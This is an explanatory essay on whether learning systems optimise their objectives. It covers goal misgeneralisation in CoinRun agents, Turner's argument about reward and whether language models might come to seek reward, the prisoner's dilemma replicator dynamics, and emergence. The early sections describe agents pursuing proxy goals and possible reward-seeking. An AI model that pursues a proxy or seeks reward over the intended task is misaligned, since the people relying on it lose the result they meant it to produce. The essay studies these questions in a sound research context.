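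The score alone can hide this kind of failure. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. The same paper reports that an agent with a different learning method did go back for the coin, without any reward information from the new levels. This suggests that the learning method matters as well as the reward, but the comparison isn't clean because that agent kept learning in the new levels and the standard one did not.

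The training levels fitted "go right" and "get the coin" equally well, so they didn't specify either goal. This answers a possible reply from a defender of the hidden specification objection, that the levels specified "go right". More varied levels can distinguish the two goals. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation became much less common when the coin was in a random place in only 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in a new level. The maze required a much larger change, since the agent kept using location as a guide until the target's position varied over quite a large area.

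These are small agents in simple games, but the argument does not depend on their size. Whenever two rules earn the same reward throughout training, the reward can't explain why the system learned one rather than the other.

### What reward strengthens

The word "optimise" can describe what training does to a system or what the system itself tries to do. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the metric that measures success in training from the target states that the agent acts to bring about. Once training ends, only the target states affect what the agent does. People keep learning throughout their lives, so both kinds of optimisation happen in them at once.

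Alex Turner, an AI researcher, made a related argument in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. The robot may not have had any thoughts about the button, in which case there are none to strengthen. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no particular reason to press the button. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He argues that training on rewards will not generally produce such agents.

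Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with the reward. If the robot's target is the only red object in the room, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people mostly do not try to maximise the number of copies of their genes.

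The urn learners are a simpler example of the same thing. Neither agent represents the payoff or tries to get it, yet their success rate rises. The phrase "optimise communication" describes how the rule changes the agents over many rounds.

Turner later added a note limiting the essay's argument to methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly. Other algorithms compute the value of every situation from the rewards that could follow it, and under the right conditions they provably find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Such an algorithm would find a large reward on the other side of the world, whereas a learner that only strengthens what it has tried might never come across it. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. It also asks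 for proofs or experiments showing when this is true.

Language models are a hard case for the argument. Their pretraining text discusses reward and training, so they may already have representations of reward that reinforcement could strengthen. Turner wrote in the essay that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement follows pretraining. Even if some systems do come to seek reward, that would be a fact about what they learned, which researchers would have to establish by testing them, as they did with the coin.

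### Does the account fit every outcome?

The slogan that what succeeds persists can explain any outcome. If signallers develop a perfect code, someone can say that successful behaviour persisted. If they develop a poor code, the explanation is that early success entrenched bad habits, and if they develop none, it is that the signals did not bring enough success. The emptiness objection is that an explanation that fits every outcome predicts nothing. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, especially if persistence is the only measure of success.

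The objection loses its force once a model states its payoffs and its rule of change in advance, because we can then calculate which outcomes the model excludes. The prisoner's dilemma is a good example, and it also shows that adaptive dynamics need not improve the average payoff. In one version, a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, a player receives:

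| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

A defector gets 1 more than a cooperator would, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would do better if both cooperated. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) calls this the most stringent form of a social dilemma.

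Now suppose that members of a large population meet at random, and let *x* be the share of cooperators. The replicator equation becomes, as *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) shows,

rate of change of *x* = −*cx*(1 − *x*)

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators always decline. The average payoff is (*b* − *c*)*x*, or 2*x* in this example, so it declines with them. If 90% of the population cooperate at the start, the equation gives:

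| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 2.2 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4.4 | 10% | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

By the end, even the defectors earn less than the cooperators did at the start. The result doesn't depend on the numbers used here. *Dynamic Motifs of Strategies in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2014) gives 5, 3, 1 and 0 as typical payoffs, and with these payoffs the average falls from 3 to 1.

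The geneticist Sewall Wright recognised long ago that selection can lower average fitness when an individual's fitness depends on how common each type is, according to *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* describes experiments with a virus that infects bacteria, in which one type had an advantage over another when it was rare but lowered the population's average fitness when it took over.

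Biologists who regard natural selection as a process of improvement can answer this with Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. *The purpose of adaptation* explains that the theorem covers only the direct effect of selection on average fitness. Fisher counted any other change separately, as a deterioration of the environment. In the example, when half the population cooperates, their share is falling at a rate of 0.25. If each type's payoff stayed the same, the shift from cooperators to non-cooperators, who have higher payoffs, would raise the average at a rate of 0.25. But everyone also meets fewer cooperators, which lowers all payoffs at a rate of 0.75, so the average falls at a rate of 0.5.

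Fisher's theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that selection optimises average payoff. The same selection that favoured the defectors also caused the average payoff to fall. A critic who counts only selection's direct effect as optimisation still needs another explanation for where the population will end up.

### Can we always find something that is being optimised?

A more flexible critic could look for another quantity that does rise. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives the condition under which the replicator equation increases some quantity by the steepest route, with distance measured in a way that suits population shares. If the players' interests coincide, that quantity is half the average payoff, which is why payoffs rise in signalling games with shared rewards. If there are only two strategies, such a quantity exists whatever the payoffs are. In the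 prisoner's dilemma, it is the cost of cooperating multiplied by the share of defectors.

The population therefore "optimises" defection under a broad definition of optimisation. But we found the quantity being optimised by working backwards from the equation, and it shows only that defectors will become more common, so in this case it is the optimisation account that risks being empty.

With three strategies, there may be no quantity that the process keeps increasing. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a draw scores 0. A population that starts with 50% playing rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors will at first shift towards paper, because there is so much rock to beat. Scissors then does well against paper, and rock does well against scissors. As Hofbauer and Sigmund explain, the shares in such a game follow a closed loop, repeatedly returning to their starting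 values. A quantity that depends only on the shares can't keep rising, because it returns to its starting value whenever the shares do. The average score, for example, is always zero.

These dynamics still make definite predictions. If a win adds more to a strategy's payoff than a loss subtracts, the population spirals in towards equal shares of each strategy. If a win adds less, the population spirals outwards, and each strategy in turn comes close to taking over. A biologist who observed the opposite would have to reject the model, or at least its payoffs.

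The argument from games does not apply to every learned system. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that a game with one player is an optimisation problem. Pretraining is close to this, because the text does not change in response to what the model learns. So although the prisoner's dilemma is good evidence that adaptive dynamics and optimisation differ, it gives us no reason to deny that pretraining is optimisation.

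### What the theory of optimisation already covers

A critic who knows the theory of optimisation can accept the examples of the coin and the imperfect codes without changing their view. Hill-climbers stop at local peaks, so signallers can get stuck with a poor code. Learning systems also tend to favour some solutions over others that fit their training equally well, which researchers call inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues themselves use this idea to explain goal misgeneralisation. The objective, the data, the learning rule and the starting point determine the result, along with any further chance events during training. The critic concludes that emergence is not an additional factor.

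This is correct, and nothing more is needed to explain the urns or the networks. But the critic has given up the simpler claim that the system has the structure because the structure improves the objective. The critic now has to describe how the process works, as does anyone who explains the structure by trial and error. For a network trained by gradient descent, the two explanations may be identical.

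The remaining disagreement is about whether to describe the result by its smallest parts, such as the value of every weight, or by a method, such as adding by rotation. By Krakauer and colleagues' standard, the higher-level description is worth having if it predicts what the system will do from much less information. For instance, someone who knows the rotation method can predict which changes to the activations will ruin the answers.

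### What the emergence account predicts

To test whether talk of emergence adds anything in a particular case, we can ask what it predicts that we could not have worked out from the objective alone:

| Case | From the objective alone | From an account of how the structure forms |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling with two states | Two codes are equally good | One of them will form, and each is equally likely |
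| Signalling with three states | Perfect codes earn the most | Some pairs will settle at a success rate of two-thirds |
| Modular addition | The network will get its training sums right | It will fail on new sums if researchers remove the rotations |
| CoinRun | The agent will do well in levels like those it trained on | It will run past a coin that has moved |
| Three-digit addition in a language model | A model that can add will have a lower prediction error | Nothing specific so far |

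The predictions for signalling games are the strongest, because they follow mathematically from the learning rule. For modular addition, researchers had to find the rotations in a trained network before they could predict the effect of removing them.

CoinRun falls in between. Before the test, someone who noticed that the coin was always on the right could have predicted that the agent might ignore a coin placed elsewhere, but couldn't have been sure. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn simple substitutes that offer frequent success, but leave open which substitutes are most likely. They needed the permeable wall to find out that the agent had learned "go right" rather than "go to the wall".

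The critic has the stronger argument in the case of three-digit addition in a large language model. Calling the ability emergent means that nobody made it an objective, which we already knew from the description of pretraining. The term would be more informative if researchers could identify the steps the model uses and predict from them which sums it will get wrong. For example, if one component handled carrying, switching it off should make the model get 478 + 365 wrong but still get 412 + 365 right.
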